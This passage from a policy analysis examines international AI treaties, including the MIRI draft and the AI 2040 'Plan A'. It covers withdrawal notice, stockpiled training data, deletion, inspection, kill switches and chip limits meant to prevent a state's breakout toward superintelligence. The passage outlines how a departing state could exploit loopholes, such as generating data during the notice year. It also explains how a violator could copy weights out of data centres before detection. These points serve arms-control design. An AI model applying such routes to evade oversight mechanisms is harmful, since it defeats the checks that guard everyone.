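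The last two points are recommendations, so they bind a buyer only if the supplier includes them in the terms of sale.

A party that left the agreement would remain responsible for its stockpile only if building or keeping it had broken a rule while the party was still bound. If the agreement did not restrict inference or storage, there would be no such violation. If it required parties to declare stored data, however, a party that had hidden a dataset would have broken that rule and would remain responsible after leaving.

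The right of return works well for chips, because inspectors can count them and check their serial numbers. A supplier could also claim the data that a buyer generated on those chips, just as the resolution covers plutonium made with supplied equipment, but the buyer could return one copy and keep another. Supplier terms would also do little to restrain the United States and China, which both make AI chips and can veto Security Council action.

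### The MIRI draft's terms

Article XV of the MIRI draft uses the same "extraordinary events" test for withdrawal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 12-month notice period is four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's and the same length as the Outer Space Treaty's. During the year, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

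None of them requires the departing state to delete, surrender or disclose stored data, and neither does a parallel draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both versions cover "ASI-enabling assets", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Inspectors might argue that these assets include data, though the only example given is chip-making equipment. In the website version, Article I forbids parties to "seek to develop" superintelligence, so a stockpile made for that purpose could be a violation if someone proved the purpose.

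The withdrawal article sets no deadlines within the notice year, so a state could generate data for 11 months and give up its chips in the twelfth. It would then need other chips to train a model on the data. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring a withdrawing state to give up its chips at the start of the notice year.

The draft's procedure for suspected violations is much faster than the Vienna Convention's. An accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. But in Scher and colleagues' version, the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a 15-member council decides by majority, so neither country could block an inspection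 alone.

If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Under Article XII, it can also recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state that has withdrawn remains subject to these actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

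Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence, but governments and lawyers dispute how far that right allows force before an armed attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea. Strikes on data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, which makes the threat of strikes less believable against the two states most able to break out.

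### Plan A's terms

Plan A would put data centres within a rival's reach. If the deal broke down, the rival could also use kill switches to destroy the chips added since the deal began, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes one such mechanism, in which American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Forethought's account of the plan includes no notice period for withdrawal and no rule about stored data.

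Forethought doubts that threatening to destroy a violator's chips would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the violator could have copied its model weights and algorithms out of the data centres. It could copy out a stockpile of training data in the same way. The other side might also decide not to act, because if it destroyed the violator's chips, it would expect to lose its own, along with most of the factories and robots that depended on them. Both sides would keep all of these if it joined the race instead.

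Suppose both sides carried out the threat and used their reserves. Forethought puts the American share of reserve computing power at 80 per cent and China's at 8 per cent. With those shares, the same data would save China ten times as many days as it would save the United States, though China would still finish later.

Plan A would also let a second kind of stockpile grow, one of banned training methods. Companies could invent new methods but would have to publish them, and governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought points out that a defector could adopt all the banned methods at once. But every party would have these methods, whereas a private dataset could give its owner a lead.

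The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes between governments before they destroy each other's chips. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better design. The objection matters for stockpiles because few governments would wreck both economies over an undeclared dataset. The MIRI draft's smaller penalties would suit such a violation better.

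### Longer notice

A notice period gives other governments time to respond before the departing state can lawfully train, but it also gives that state time to generate data lawfully. The table shows how many days the state in the worked example would still need after its exit if it kept all its chips, generated data throughout the notice period, and left the 60 days of fixed work until afterwards.

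| Chips | Three months' notice: without → with a stockpile | Twelve months' notice: without → with a stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,480 → 235 | 2,210 → 235 |
| 10,000 | 221 → 78 | 78 → 78 |
| 100,000 | 62 → 62 | 62 → 62 |

A year's notice removes the advantage of an existing stockpile for a party with 10,000 chips, and three months' notice removes it for a party with 100,000. Other governments benefit from the warning. They would have about 150 days before the party with 100,000 chips could finish if it gave three months' notice, and about 14 months if it gave a year's notice, compared with 62 days if it gave none.

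All of this assumes that the departing state waits until it exits to train. If a party with 10,000 chips and a stockpile started training on the day it gave notice, it would finish before even a three-month notice period ended. A notice period therefore needs inspection to support it. A very long one might also lead a state to cheat or walk out instead of giving notice.

A notice rule adds nothing when an agreement lapses, because every party knows the expiry date. Negotiators could replace the fixed expiry with automatic renewal, so that a party wanting to leave would have to give notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members took a similar step in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely. But a party planning a covert breakout would not give notice, however long the required period.

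### Deletion and joint custody

An agreement could require a departing party to delete its declared data. Inspectors can confirm that a particular disk no longer holds the data by overwriting it with random data and reading that back, but they can't rule out copies elsewhere. A cryptographic commitment can show that a party once had a file, but not that the party no longer has it.

Joint custody has the same weakness. The parties could encrypt the data and each hold part of the key, so that neither could read it alone, even after seizing the building where it was stored. This would protect the deposited copy, but the owner might have kept an unencrypted one.

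Even honest deletion would have a limited effect, because a party that still had the teacher model's weights could regenerate the data in 23 days with 100,000 chips.

If the agreement lapses, a rule requiring both parties to delete their stockpiles could make cheating more rewarding. Suppose two parties have 10,000 chips each and start work on the same day. If both have kept equally good stockpiles, they finish together after 78 days. If both promised to delete their data but only one did, the one that kept its data finishes almost eight months ahead. The honest party could protect itself by generating new data just before the agreement expires, but that would defeat the purpose of the rule.

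Requiring deletion is more useful in a withdrawal than in a covert breakout, and its value is mainly legal. A state that secretly kept a copy would breach the agreement while still bound by it, and would remain responsible after it withdrew. A whistleblower could then report a definite violation. In a covert breakout, the party never reaches the point at which it must delete the data, and it may never have declared the data it plans to use.

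### Inspection after notice

A state that has given notice is still bound until its withdrawal takes effect, so inspectors can normally stay until then. The MIRI draft also requires the state to help inspectors certify that it won't be able to break out. To keep inspectors in place after that date, negotiators would need a clause that survives withdrawal, or supply contracts like those Resolution 1887 recommends.

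Inspectors could quickly report a training run at a declared site. If the state expelled them, as North Korea did, the expulsion would also be a warning. In the worked example, a state with 100,000 chips finishes 62 days after starting the fixed work. Governments would have about two months to respond if they learned of it on the first day, and about one month if they learned halfway through.

After a lapse, training would be lawful, so inspectors would have no violation to report. They could still show each side how far the other had got, which would make either side less likely to rush because of a false rumour. Visits to declared sites would not reveal a covert project unless chips went missing, so governments would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to find one. The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

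### Disclosure to all parties

An agreement could also require parties to declare what they had stored. A declaration may be incomplete, so it would give other governments only a minimum estimate of a stockpile.

Disclosure could help most in a lapse. If both parties can see that their stockpiles are similar, each has less reason to fear that the other will finish months ahead. In a withdrawal, an inventory would show the remaining parties how urgently they had to act. But the departing state might understate its holdings to avoid alarming them, or disclose everything to convince them that it was too late to intervene. A covert violator would leave out the data that mattered, though the false declaration would be another violation for investigators to find.

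Plan A would require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. But 80,000 Hours notes that data centres serving customers would remain private. A company could generate training data there without publishing it.

Governments might still be able to see that data. The critical essay *AI 2040* describes optical taps that would let them read inference traffic as plain text, and warns that they could then watch almost everything people did with AI. Strict guarantees against keeping records would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. If negotiators used the taps to look for stockpiles, they would add another purpose to a system that its critics already consider too intrusive.

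### Restricting chips when a party gives notice

Controls on chips avoid the problem of hidden copies, because a party can't train on data without computing power. In the worked example, training takes 175,000 chip-days even if the stockpile is perfect and nobody ever finds it. Suppose negotiators want a departing party to need at least a year after its exit. After subtracting the 60 days of fixed work, they could let it keep about

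175,000 / 305 ≈ 570 chips.

If a stockpile could be ruled out, the limit would be about 8,200 chips. Because there may be one, the safe limit is about a fourteenth of that. Inspectors could enforce the lower limit without opening any files.

The departing state might refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues suggest several mechanisms that wouldn't need its cooperation, although their draft doesn't include them. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's large clusters, or new chips could require continuing approval from several governments. States could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. The critical essay warns that, under Plan A's version, a rival might use such power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could gain an advantage by disabling everyone's.

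These controls are most effective in a withdrawal, where the notice can trigger them before the state is free to train. A lapse has no notice, so the agreement would have to release chips gradually after the expiry date, starting with a small share. If a party with 100,000 chips got back a tenth of them, those could do the worked example's training in 18 days. A covert breakout also gives no notice, and a kill switch would not affect hidden chips. Once governments had discovered the project, they could use the switch on the violator's declared chips, which would at least prevent those chips from being used in it.

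Chip limits also can't prevent a party from using a very small dataset. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could run Lu and colleagues' offline training stage in less than four days. A state that kept an existing model's weights and a few thousand good examples could therefore improve the model in a narrow field even after surrendering every large cluster.
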